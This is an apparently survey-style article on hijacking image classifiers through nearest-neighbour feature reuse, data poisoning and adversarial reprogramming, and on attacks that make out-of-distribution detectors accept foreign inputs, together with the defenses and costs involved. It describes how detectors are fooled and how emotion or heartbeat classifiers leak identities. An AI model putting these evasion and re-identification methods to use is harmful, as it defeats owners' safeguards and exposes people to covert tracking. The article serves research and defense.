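Suppose an emotion classifier gives the scores $(5, 1, 0)$ for a photograph of Anna and $(1, 4, 2)$ for one of Ben. A new photograph receives $(4, 1, 1)$. The attacker ignores the predicted emotion and compares the scores. The new scores are at a distance of 1.4 from Anna's and 4.4 from Ben's, so the attacker concludes that the new photograph shows Anna.

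Because the labels come from the examples, the attacker's task can have more classes than the model. Ghorbel and colleagues used networks trained on two to ten digit classes to recognise up to 40 people. Accuracy generally fell as the number of people per digit class rose, but a ResNet-9 still exceeded 80% in one case with five times as many people as digit classes.

The paper's main example is an emotion classifier that identifies people. On photographs of 40 people who weren't in the training data, two of the four networks picked the right person more than 60% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Another part of the paper gives lower figures for what appear to be the same two networks and dataset: 56% and 48% with feature vectors, and 32% and 23% with class scores. All of these figures are far above guessing, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

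Success varied with the task. A classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays distinguished viral from bacterial infections with up to 78% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Age and ethnicity classifiers identified a person's gender with only 53% to 63% accuracy.

Ghorbel and colleagues suggest that oversized networks learn more than their task requires. As evidence, they cite emotion classifiers that got better at identifying people when made wider, although the gains were modest and some networks didn't improve on every task.

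### Does the model need to know anything about the task?

Networks with no connection to faces or digits often did just as well. The table gives accuracy with feature vectors first, then with class scores. Ghorbel and colleagues don't report how many reference pictures they used per class in these tests.

| Target model | MNIST digits | CIFAR-100 | 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet | 93% / 91% | 23% / 20% | 91% / 87% |
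| MobileNet trained on ImageNet | 86% / 85% | 15% / 14% | 76% / 73% |
| ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 | 91% / 62% | 13% / 6% | 94% / 64% |
| MobileNet trained on CIFAR-10 | 58% / 57% | 7% / 6% | 49% / 43% |
| Small network with random weights | 80% / 30% | 5% / 2.3% | not reported |
| Guessing | 10% | 1% | 2.5% |

An ImageNet network identified the 40 people more reliably than the emotion classifiers did, so the emotion classifiers' success is weak evidence that they had learned to recognise faces. Two further sets of faces, one of celebrities and one of computer-generated people, must be very easy, because even the networks trained on CIFAR-10 scored 99% to 100% on them.

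The number of values the model returns also matters. An ImageNet model returns 1,000 class scores and a CIFAR-10 model only ten, which may be why the ResNet-50 lost about 30 points on digits and faces when the attacker had only its scores. In another test, accuracy rose as Ghorbel and colleagues used more of an ImageNet model's highest scores, then levelled off at around 100 scores.

The random network is the most revealing case, although the paper labels it inconsistently. The caption and the text describe its weights as random, but the column headings describe them as trained on pictures of emotions. If the weights were random, an untrained network labeled 80% of digits correctly.

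Ghorbel and colleagues explain this with work on random projections. Multiplying a set of long vectors by a suitable random matrix gives much shorter vectors with nearly the same distances between them. A network isn't linear, so this result doesn't strictly apply. But they cite a proof that deep random networks also preserve much of the structure of the data, and shrink the distances between similar inputs more than those between dissimilar ones. Two pictures of a 7 with similar pixels therefore produce similar responses in the network.

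SnatchML does not need feature alignment. The features of the digits can lie anywhere, as long as pictures of the same digit lie close together. SnatchML can also use a model trained on a different kind of signal, but with little success. Networks that classify heartbeats recognised spoken digits 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Changing the weights through the training data

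An attacker who can influence training can change what the model computes instead of relying on what it already computes. Salem, Backes and Zhang disguise the images they add to the training data. According to Ghorbel and colleagues, an encoder-decoder network makes these images look like the deployed task's images. The attacker has to get them into the training set, but the model's owner does the training. Similar attacks exist for models that generate text.

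Of two recent variants, CAMH (He et al.) requires the attacker to manipulate the model itself, while Osmosis Distillation (Shi et al.) again works through data the victim trains on. Someone who can only query a finished model cannot use either attack.

Ghorbel and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from access to training. As an upper limit for SnatchML, they trained the same networks openly on both the deployed task and the attacker's task. The table shows the results for a small convolutional network deployed to estimate age from a photograph.

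| Attacker's task | Guessing | SnatchML, class scores | SnatchML, features | Trained on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 61.2% | 62.6% | 87.5% |
| Ethnicity | 20% | 38.4% | 39.7% | 75.4% |

A real poisoning attack may fall short of the results in the last column, because the attacker has to hide the added data and doesn't control the rest of the training. Other training can also erase the effect, as Li and colleagues observed after a single poisoned update in federated learning.

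Poisoning removes the need for alignment in a different way. The model trains on the attacker's images, so they are no longer foreign to it, and its feature extractor learns to place them where the head gives the intended labels. The disguise may make their pixels resemble those of the deployed task, but its purpose is to keep the owner from noticing.

### How much of the task the target model performs

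With an adversarial program, the target model does all the computation that depends on the individual picture. The attacker adds the same pattern to every picture and looks up the model's answer in a list. Most of the attacker's effort goes into preparation. A program for Inception V3 that surrounds an MNIST digit has about 266,000 adjustable values, and Elsayed and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 program for 300,000 steps.

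Here the model supplies the computation, but not necessarily any knowledge of the task. When its weights are random, all the information about digits comes from the labeled examples the attacker used to train the program. Trained weights raise accuracy on MNIST by a few points. Their benefit on CIFAR-10 is unclear, because neither Elsayed and colleagues nor Englert and Lazić tried that task on random networks.

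A poisoned model supplies both, since its weights store what it has learned about the attacker's task. HijackFL requires the attacker to do a small part of the work by comparing the model's responses to the different cloaks.

SnatchML performs much more of the task outside the model. The attacker compares each picture with labeled examples using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which can also work on raw pixels without any neural network. The model only supplies features to compare instead of pixels. These features seem to help on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 23% with features from the ImageNet ResNet-18 and 5% with those from the random network, although the two networks also differ in architecture. The benefit is doubtful for digits and faces. Ghorbel and colleagues compare these results with guessing but give no figures for raw pixels, which would show how much of the accuracy comes from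 the target model.

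## Whether detectors of unfamiliar inputs notice

A model's owner can add an OOD detector to reject pictures unrelated to the deployed task. Whether the detector flags an altered picture depends on what its score is computed from and whether the attacker took that score into account.

### What the scores use

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence. It ignores the overall level of the class scores, so (5, 1, 1) and (−5, −9, −9) give the same confidence. The energy score keeps this level by computing

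$$\log \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

which is 5.04 for the first picture and −4.96 for the second. A low value suggests that the picture fits none of the classes.

Other detectors measure distances between feature vectors. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, describe one that uses the Mahalanobis distance. From the training pictures, it computes a mean feature vector $\mu_k$ for each class $k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary within the classes and how they vary together. The score of a picture with features $z$ is

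$$\min_k \,(z - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_k)$$

A deviation raises the score more in a feature that normally varies little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 1 adds 1 to the score if it is in the first feature and 100 if it is in the second. A nearest-neighbour detector does not depend on the classes having a particular shape. It stores the feature vectors of the training pictures and uses the distance from $z$ to the $k$-th closest of them.

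A discriminator is a separate network that learns to tell in-distribution inputs from OOD ones, using either pixels or features. Training it requires real or artificial examples of both kinds of input.

Likelihood scores, such as Glow's, and an autoencoder's reconstruction error use the whole picture instead of the classifier's features.

### Equal features force equal scores

Confidence, energy, the two distance scores and any discriminator that works on features all have the form $S(x) = h(f(x))$, where $f$ is the feature extractor and $h$ is some further calculation. If an altered X-ray $x'$ has the same features as a training picture $x_{in}$, then

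$$S(x') = h(f(x')) = h(f(x_{in})) = S(x_{in})$$

A detector that accepts the training picture must also accept the X-ray, whatever $h$ is, because $h$ receives the same input for both.

In practice the match is only approximate. Suppose $h$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between feature vectors. Then

$$|S(x') - S(x_{in})| \le L\,\|f(x') - f(x_{in})\|$$

For the nearest-neighbour score, $L$ is 1, because moving a vector can't change its distance to any stored vector by more than the distance moved. Liang and colleagues usually reduced the average error to less than 0.1% of the largest feature. If the largest feature is 5 and the error is the same size in each of 512 features, the two vectors are less than $0.005\sqrt{512} \approx 0.11$ apart, so their nearest-neighbour scores differ by less than that too. If no class score changes by more than 0.1, confidence changes by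 at most 0.05.

The Mahalanobis distance can be much more sensitive. An error of 0.05 in a feature that normally varies by 0.01 is five standard deviations, so this detector may flag a mismatch that looks negligible by ordinary distance. An attacker who knows about the detector can optimize the input directly against its score.

Some attacks, such as HijackFL, match inputs to anchor features instead of to a real picture. If those anchors lie far from the features of real photographs, a distance detector could reject cloaked digits that a confidence threshold would accept.

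The argument also doesn't cover scores that use more than the feature vector. A reconstruction score compares pixels, although MagNet's poor results on CIFAR-10 show that this isn't always enough. Other detectors check how the classifier responds to changed copies of a picture. The classifier may respond differently to two pictures with the same features once the detector adds noise $n$ to both, because $f(x') = f(x_{in})$ does not imply $f(x' + n) = f(x_{in} + n)$. The attacker then has to match the classifier's responses over a whole neighbourhood of the training picture.

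### Two directions of attack

Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, distinguish two ways to attack a detector that rejects inputs whose score $g$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

- In an OOD→ID attack, $x$ is foreign, and the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ within the budget so that $g(x + \delta) \le \tau$. The detector then accepts the foreign picture.
- In an ID→OOD attack, $x$ is an ordinary picture, and the attacker looks for a change so that $g(x + \delta) > \tau$. The detector then rejects a picture it should accept.

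With a CIFAR-10 classifier, the first attack makes the detector accept a handwritten four, and the second makes it reject a photograph of a horse. The altered X-ray and the cloaked digits are examples of the first kind. The second kind can make an owner's working system refuse legitimate inputs.

Some tests alter both in-distribution and OOD pictures. This is harder for the detector because the two sets of scores move towards each other, in effect doubling the budget. An AUROC from such a test doesn't measure how well the detector handles an OOD→ID attack alone.

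### What happened when attackers aimed at the detector

In 2022, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that earlier defenses had often passed tests that were too easy. Some tests used very small perturbations, and others attacked the classifier instead of the detector. Their new test used the gradient of the detection score to search for perturbations, with a budget of 8 of 255 levels. The table shows AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, averaged over eight OOD datasets ranging from digits to flowers.

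| Detector | No attack | ID→OOD | OOD→ID | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, confidence | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| OpenGAN, discriminator on features | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ALOE, confidence | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

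Without an attack, the vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance separated out-of-distribution images from in-distribution ones almost perfectly. When an attack altered both kinds of image, the detector ranked nearly every out-of-distribution image as more familiar than every in-distribution one.

ATOM and ALOE are adversarially trained defenses. ATOM alters only OOD pictures during training, which helps little against ID→OOD attacks (AUROC 0.156). ALOE alters both ID and OOD pictures, and trains the classifier to assign equal probability to every class for the OOD ones.

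Azizmalayeri and colleagues report that almost all earlier defenses did worse than guessing under attack. All of them did when the attack altered both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. When it altered only the out-of-distribution images, a few adversarially trained detectors still scored above 0.5 (chance) on CIFAR-10, and the best reached 0.648.

Their own defense, ATD, trains a discriminator $D$ on top of a feature extractor $f$ that has already gone through adversarial training. A generator $G$ turns random numbers $u$ into artificial feature vectors and tries to fool the discriminator, whose output should be high for ordinary pictures and low for everything else. The two networks compete over

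$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{in} \log \min_{x'} D(f(x')) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{out} \log\big(1 - \max_{x'} D(f(x'))\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_u \log\big(1 - D(G(u))\big)$$

The first term uses ordinary pictures altered by an attack to look unfamiliar. The second uses real outliers, here photographs of food, altered by an attack to look ordinary. The third uses the generated vectors, which need no further attack because the generator is already trained to produce vectors that the discriminator misclassifies. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.5.

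The feature extractor was essential. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced it with one that had only ordinary training, AUROC under the OOD→ID attack dropped from 0.862 to 0.147. This drop is expected from the argument from equal features, because a carefully trained discriminator helps little if small pixel changes can move the features almost anywhere.

They also altered ordinary pictures to attack either the classifier or the detector. OSAD, an older defense, had an AUROC of 0.813 under attacks on the classifier and 0.544 under attacks on the detector. ATD's AUROC was 0.918 and 0.837, respectively. A detector can therefore look much safer than it is if the test attacks only the classifier.

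ATD also has limits. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, its AUROC was 0.877 without an attack, 0.739 when the foreign pictures were altered and 0.553 when the ordinary pictures were altered too. A small two-dimensional experiment also suggested that training against altered outliers can make a detector less tolerant of altered ordinary inputs, because it tightens the boundary around the ordinary data.

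HALO, published in February 2025, is meant to manage such trade-offs by giving each goal its own term in the loss. One term rewards correct decisions on unaltered inputs, and another rewards keeping the same decision after an attack. A third uses pictures with twice the usual perturbation, labeled by an ordinary classifier, to keep the network from extending its stable regions further than necessary. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report average AUROC gains over the next best method of 3.15 points without an attack, 6.79 under OOD→ID attacks, 8.99 under ID→OOD attacks, and 5.44 when both ID and OOD pictures were altered.

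### Feature extractors that anyone can download

ATD and HALO require the owner to train the network. Many owners instead download a foundation model, a large network trained on very varied data, and leave its weights unchanged. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley pointed out in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (2023) that an attacker can often guess which model an owner has downloaded, because a few models account for most downloads.

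Their tests used CLIP as the classifier, with a detector called Maximum Concept Matching, which turns the similarities between the picture and the class names into probabilities and uses the largest as its score. The score depends only on the picture's vector, so two pictures with the same vector again get the same score.

For the OOD→ID attack, the experimenters started from random noise and moved its vector towards the vector of one class name. They didn't need the other class names, any pictures of the class or the detector's threshold. The table shows results for 37 breeds of cats and dogs (OxfordPets) and for 20 ImageNet classes. The detector's threshold accepts 95% of ordinary pictures.

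| Attacker's knowledge | Classes | Chosen label | AUROC | Altered noise accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model | OxfordPets | 100% | 0.002 | 100% |
| Exact model | ImageNet-20 | 100% | 0.000 | 100% |
| Other CLIP models | OxfordPets | 77.8% | 0.796 | 69.4% |
| Other CLIP models | ImageNet-20 | 94.0% | 0.716 | 82.6% |

The detector failed completely when the attacker had guessed the model correctly. The transfer results show why a single measure can mislead. An AUROC of 0.796 means the detector still usually ranked the altered noise as more unusual than an ordinary picture, but a threshold lenient enough for ordinary use let 69% of the altered noise through.

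The ID→OOD attack changed each pixel of a picture by at most 16 levels to move the picture's vector away from where it started. Perturbations from two CLIP models caused other CLIP models to reject, on average, 96% of pet pictures and 67% of pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, whereas the threshold would normally reject 5%. The perturbations also transferred to DINOv2 and SWAG, foundation models trained with different methods.

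The two sets of results come from different starting pictures and don't show which direction is easier. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley left natural foreign pictures, such as an X-ray, for later work. The noise experiment does show that a feature extractor trained on very varied pictures isn't automatically a safe basis for a detector. Yang and colleagues had found that DINOv2 features separated foreign pictures almost perfectly, but they tested only pictures that no attack had altered.

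### Two meanings of robustness

A post-hoc detector works with an already trained classifier. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) noticed that researchers used "robust" for two properties of such detectors. Some meant that the detector should notice when a picture has been changed to fool the classifier, and others that it should keep making correct decisions when an attack targets the detector itself.

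Lorenz and colleagues studied the first property with 16 post-hoc detectors. They altered ordinary pictures until the classifier mislabeled them, then measured how well each detector separated the altered pictures from unaltered ones. The table shows AUROC for five detectors on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Projected gradient descent altered pictures by at most 4 levels, and DeepFool looked for the smallest change that crossed a class boundary.

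| Detector | Projected gradient descent | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 1.000 | 0.492 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.952 | 0.651 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.557 | 0.581 |
| Confidence | 0.041 | 0.608 |
| Energy | 0.001 | 0.638 |

The relative version of the Mahalanobis score subtracts a picture's distance to the training data as a whole. Both versions did well against the first attack, but the plain one was no better than guessing against DeepFool, probably because gradient descent keeps altering the picture after the label has changed. This produces extreme class scores, which a confidence detector rates as very familiar, and unusual combinations of features, which the Mahalanobis distance picks up. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, so there is much less to detect.

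None of these results covers an attacker who alters an out-of-distribution image to fool the detector. The vision transformer in the 2022 tests also used a Mahalanobis score, and its AUROC fell to 0.495 under an OOD→ID attack aimed at that score. The networks and data differ, but there is no sign that Mahalanobis distance is itself robust to such attacks.

The two meanings can require opposite behaviour from a detector. Lorenz and colleagues count flagging an altered photograph of a horse as a success. For ATD and HALO, the same response is an error because the picture still shows a horse.

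Lorenz and colleagues also propose four steps for testing detectors: using strong attacks, moving beyond small networks and CIFAR-10, planning for attackers' countermeasures, and finally testing attacks adapted to the detector, including OOD→ID attacks. They recommend at least the first step for every new detector and don't consider the last one the ultimate goal of the field. But the last step is the relevant one for an owner worried about hijacking.

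### Training for smoother features

One recent defense changes how the network learns, and another leaves the network unchanged. Li, Chang and Chen present the first, SaGD, in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (August 2025). Unlike ATD, SaGD doesn't need a collection of outliers for training.

SaGD combines three techniques. One is to train the network on pictures altered by an attack called Jitter. Jitter adds random noise to its objective and shrinks the perturbation once the attack succeeds, so that the altered pictures don't differ too much from ordinary ones.

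Second, the network arranges its features in two curved spaces. On a sphere, one loss pulls pictures of a class towards a common point and pushes the points of different classes apart. In a hyperbolic space, which suits nested categories, another loss brings pictures of the same class together. Tight groups leave more empty space where unfamiliar pictures can stand out.

Third, SaGD looks for weights at which the loss is flat. Adversarial training tends to produce a rugged loss, where a small change in the weights $\theta$ makes a large difference. Sharpness-aware minimisation therefore takes a step of length $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss most and uses the gradient from there:

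$$\theta_{new} = \theta - \eta\, \nabla L\!\left(\theta + \rho\, \frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. SaGD uses a version of this formula for curved spaces. After training, the detector is an ordinary nearest-neighbour score on the features.

Li, Chang and Chen tested SaGD with six OOD datasets of scenes, objects and textures. Five kinds of attack changed the pixel values of both in-distribution and OOD images by up to 8 levels. The table compares SaGD's AUROC with the AUROC they reported for ATD. The average covers the five attacks and the test without an attack.

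| In-distribution data | Defense | No attack | Projected gradient descent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ATD | 0.942 | 0.796 | 0.874 |
| CIFAR-10 | SaGD | 0.958 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATD | 0.829 | 0.662 | 0.774 |
| CIFAR-100 | SaGD | 0.873 | 0.881 | 0.876 |

On CIFAR-10, the projected gradient descent attack had little effect on SaGD. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary pictures, SaGD accepted 29% of the foreign ones under attack and 22% without it. It also kept an AUROC of 0.930 against AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks.

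But these standard classification attacks seem not to have targeted the detector, and the paper describes none that follows the gradient of the nearest-neighbour score. The CIFAR-100 results support this reading, because AUROC was higher under attack (0.881) than without one (0.873). An effective attack on the score wouldn't raise AUROC, since the attacker could do better by leaving the pictures unchanged.

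The attacks also need a label to move a picture away from, and an out-of-distribution picture has no correct label. Changing the label the model gives it may not bring its features closer to the training data. The 0.947 is therefore not comparable with the 0.693 that ATD reached under an attack that directly targeted its detector and altered both in-distribution and out-of-distribution pictures.

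SaGD still accepts any picture whose features match those of the training data closely enough, so it can help only by making such a match require a larger change to the picture. Adversarial training may well have this effect, but Li, Chang and Chen did not test this directly by altering an out-of-distribution picture until its features aligned with training features.

Most of the gain came from adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, average AUROC was 0.795 with the two spaces alone and 0.945 after adding training on Jitter pictures. Sharpness-aware minimisation raised it only to 0.948, although it cut the average share of accepted foreign pictures from 32% to 28%. The results depended heavily on the training attack. Average AUROC fell to 0.717 with projected gradient descent instead of Jitter, and AUROC was 0.603 without any attack.

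### Scoring noisy copies

ROSS, from May 2026, works with a classifier that is already in use. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) introduce it in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*. It takes any existing detection score, with high values for familiar pictures, and applies it to 25 noisy copies of the input. From the 25 results it computes two numbers:

- The median $m$ is the middle value, which a few extreme results hardly affect.
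- The median absolute deviation $d$ is the typical distance of the results from that median, and measures how unstable the score is.

Stoica and colleagues expect scores to be more stable for ordinary pictures than for foreign ones. Some very unusual pictures also have stable scores, however, because the network responds to them with constant low confidence. ROSS therefore rewards stability only above a threshold $t$, which 95% of ordinary pictures exceed:

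$$S_{ROSS} = \min(t, m) + \max(0,\, m - t)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{d}\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.05$$

In an invented example with $t = 0.6$, two pictures each have a median of 0.8. The final score is 1.8 for the one with a deviation of 0.01 and 0.9 for the one with a deviation of 0.1. A third picture with a median of 0.4 keeps a score of 0.4, however small its deviation.

The main tests used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar pictures came from six datasets, including digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The next table shows AUROC on CIFAR-10 for two base scores, confidence and fDBD. fDBD estimates how far a picture's features are from the boundaries between classes. PRO is an earlier method that alters each picture to lower its score and checks how far the score falls.

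| Detector | OOD→ID, 2 levels | OOD→ID, 4 levels | OOD→ID, 8 levels | ID→OOD, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.038 | 0.279 |
| Confidence with ROSS | 0.777 | 0.700 | 0.527 | 0.523 |
| fDBD | 0.695 | 0.435 | 0.179 | 0.355 |
| fDBD with PRO | 0.749 | 0.476 | 0.196 | 0.541 |
| fDBD with ROSS | 0.810 | 0.746 | 0.588 | 0.591 |

ROSS protects about equally well against attacks in both directions, whereas PRO helps mainly against ID→OOD attacks. Under the OOD→ID attack with a budget of 8 levels, ROSS's AUROC is 39 points higher than PRO's but still only 0.588, and at the usual threshold the detector accepts 82% of the altered OOD images. On CIFAR-100 with the same budget, every version of ROSS did worse than guessing, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.447.

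The added noise also makes the detector worse at its normal task. The table shows the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with GEN, a score of how evenly the class probabilities are spread. Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1 for their main tests.

| Noise level | No attack | OOD→ID, 4 levels | OOD→ID, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.557 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.667 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
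| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.572 | 0.505 |

In these tests, the attacker followed the gradient of the base score and ignored the noisy copies. Stoica and colleagues argue that this gives the attacker the most precise signal. They also tried an adaptive attack on ROSS that averages gradients over random copies. It was weaker than the standard attack, leaving AUROC about 3 points higher. They tested it on one dataset, with a budget of 4 levels and a version of ROSS with five copies, so a better adaptive attack may exist. ROSS itself computes no gradients, but this offers little protection because an attacker can compute them through the network for each noisy copy.

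Foreign pictures have less stable scores only in some cases. With GEN on CIFAR-10, the deviation alone separated the two kinds of picture with an AUROC of 0.705. The AUROC was only 0.344 on CIFAR-100 and 0.384 on ImageNet, so foreign pictures tended to have more stable scores there. On these last two datasets, ROSS performed almost exactly like the median alone when there was no attack. Its gains under attack on CIFAR-100 may therefore come mostly from the median, but the attack results don't include the median alone. The ImageNet tests included no attacks.

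ROSS adds little computing time because the 25 copies can go through the network together. On a consumer graphics card, the time per picture rose from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds. In principle, the argument from equal features also doesn't apply to ROSS, since it uses the features of the noisy copies rather than those of the picture itself. An experiment on aligned X-rays could show whether their features stay close to those of the training data after ROSS adds noise.

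### What a certificate guarantees

Attack experiments can show that a detector fails, but not that every attack within the budget will. Certified OOD detection, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues list as a separate line of research, aims for a proof. If high scores mean familiar pictures, a certificate for a foreign picture $x$ is a number $u$ such that

$$S(x + \delta) \le u \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

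If the upper bound $u$ on a picture's score is below the detector's threshold, no change within the budget can get the picture accepted, whatever the attacker knows. Replacing the score of every OOD test picture with its $u$ and then computing AUROC gives a lower bound on the detector's AUROC under any OOD→ID attack within the budget on that test set.

Median smoothing, the first step in ROSS, allows a proof of this kind. Suppose the detector adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value and uses the exact median $m(x)$ of the resulting scores. For any change of $L_2$ length up to $r$,

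$$q_{\Phi(-r/\sigma)}(x) \;\le\; m(x + \delta) \;\le\; q_{\Phi(r/\sigma)}(x)$$

Here $q_p(x)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the noisy scores of $x$ falls, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $r$ equals $\sigma$, the median after the attack must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original noisy scores.

This guarantee covers only very small changes. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an $L_2$ change of one standard deviation, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by less than half a brightness level. A budget of 8 levels per value permits an $L_2$ change of 1.74, or more than 17 standard deviations. The upper percentile is then so close to 100% that the bound rules out practically nothing. The percentiles are also only roughly estimated from 25 copies. Stoica and colleagues therefore claim resistance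 in experiments, not a certificate.

If a change of length 5 gives an X-ray the features of a photograph, any correct upper bound on a feature-based score within that radius must be at least as high as the photograph's score, so it can't guarantee that the detector will notice the altered X-ray. A useful certificate therefore requires a network on which such a small change can't make the features match, or a score that uses something other than the features.

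Even then, it covers only the starting pictures, norm and budget specified in the proof, as does the provable defense that Sehwag and colleagues tested. It therefore doesn't cover HijackFL's much larger cloaks or the pictures that Hu and Pang generated.

The results for Certified Certain Uncertainty show how much the starting picture matters. The method withstood the attack of Liang and colleagues, but it guarantees low confidence only for inputs far from the training data in pixel space, such as noise. Other photographs can lie much closer. Li, Chang and Chen tested the method on pictures of scenes, objects and textures, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, and it accepted more than 60% of these unfamiliar pictures on average.

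## What misuse of this kind is worth, and how an owner can prevent it

In *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Backes and Zhang name two harms to the owner of a hijacked model. The owner may be blamed for a service they never offered (an accountability risk), and the attacker may run an application at the owner's expense (parasitic computing). Li and colleagues cite the same two harms as the reason to worry about HijackFL. Both papers present them as possibilities, and their evidence is from laboratory experiments.

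### Blame for the attacker's service

Salem, Backes and Zhang imagine an attacker who turns a harmless image classifier into one that recognises faces in pornographic films or guesses people's sexuality from their faces. If this became public, the owner might have to explain why their model can do it.

The accusation is most plausible after poisoning, because a poisoned model has learned the attacker's task. Anyone with suitable pictures and the list that translates its labels could demonstrate the ability on the owner's model. HijackFL leaves the honestly trained weights unchanged, and the model outputs only its usual labels, such as "airplane". Only the attacker has the cloaks and the translation. Since attackers can make even random networks classify digits, a successful hijack is also little evidence of what the owner built. An accusation could still damage the owner's reputation before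 anyone established this.

Ghorbel and colleagues add a case in which the owner is the culprit. A company installs cameras with an emotion classifier from a trusted vendor, then secretly uses the classifier's responses to track people. An inspector would find an approved model and unaltered pictures. They argue that this undermines regulation that judges a model's risk by the task it was trained for, as parts of the EU's AI Act do. But a company that has the pictures could run an ordinary face recogniser on them elsewhere. The hijack's added benefit to the company is that it hides the tracking from an audit of the installed software.

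### What the computing is worth

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) puts the price of commercial image classifiers such as Clarifai's, Google's and Microsoft's at $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports that Clarifai charged $2.40 per 1,000. For commercial face recognition, *From Head to Tail* (2025) gives a price of $1 or more per 1,000 calls.

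HijackFL sends one query per cloak, so an attacker distinguishing nine digits pays for nine queries per answer. The table compares the cost of different ways to read 1,000 digits, at $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 classifier queries.

| Method | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HijackFL, all nine cloaks | 9,000 | $9–13.50 |
| HijackFL, stopping at the right cloak | 5,000 on average | $5–7.50 |
| Adversarial program | 1,000 | $1–1.50, plus preparation |
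| General image-and-text model | 1,000 | about $1.30–1.80 |
| The attacker's own small classifier | 0 | a little computing time |

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) estimates that 121 image queries to a general model cost between $0.154 on GPT-5 and $0.213 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Someone can use such a query to read a digit without an attack.

Salem, Backes and Zhang measure the attacker's saving by the price of hosting a model on Google's servers in Europe, which is $0.11 to $2.44 an hour. HijackFL needs nine paid queries per answer, so it costs more than the cheapest server once the attacker reads more than about 12 digits an hour, and more than the most expensive server at more than about 270 digits an hour.

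The attacker could also classify the digits without the target model. In the experiment with CIFAR-10 and digits, Li and colleagues gave the attacker 54,000 labeled digits. A small network trained on that many misclassifies about 1% of digits or fewer, whereas HijackFL misclassified more than 7% at its best. A participant in federated learning also already has a near copy of the global model. They could run the cloaked digits through this copy instead of the target model, or replace its head and train it directly on digits.

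If the attacker reuses their copy of the model, the owner never sees the queries sent to it. An owner who suspects this needs a way to recognise their model inside someone else's product. *UniReFP* (2026) develops a fingerprint that identifies vision models, and considers attackers who remove 70% of the weights in the backbone before rebuilding it for another task.

Misusing a model is more worthwhile when access is free, and Salem, Backes and Zhang have publicly available models in mind. But an attacker who wants to classify digits still saves little, because a digit classifier takes very little compute to run. The saving becomes substantial only if the attacker's task needs a large model, and the attacks do worse on harder tasks, as HijackFL did on traffic signs and adversarial programs did on CIFAR-10.

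An attacker gains more from tasks with few labeled examples. In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues reprogrammed ImageNet networks to grade retinal photographs and classify skin lesions, with about 80% accuracy. Their attacker has no access to the weights, so it estimates each gradient by submitting a picture once with the current program and $q$ more times with small random changes. They report that preparing a program takes between 43,680 and 134,400 queries, which would cost between $44 and $202.

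These counts seem too low because each equals $q + 1$ queries per picture in the test set, while the attacker prepares the program on the training set. With the paper's settings of ten passes over 3,000 retinal photographs and 46 queries per photograph in each pass, the attacker would need 1.38 million queries, which would cost at least $1,380. An owner who charges ordinary prices therefore already removes much of the incentive for parasitic computing.

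### When the answers are about people

Cost matters less to an attacker who wants information that the owner did not mean to reveal. Ghorbel and colleagues tested networks that sort heartbeat recordings by type of irregularity. Using one network's class scores, their SnatchML attack picked the right person out of 90 in 30% of cases and had that person among its top five guesses in 54%. Random guessing would achieve about 1% and 6%.

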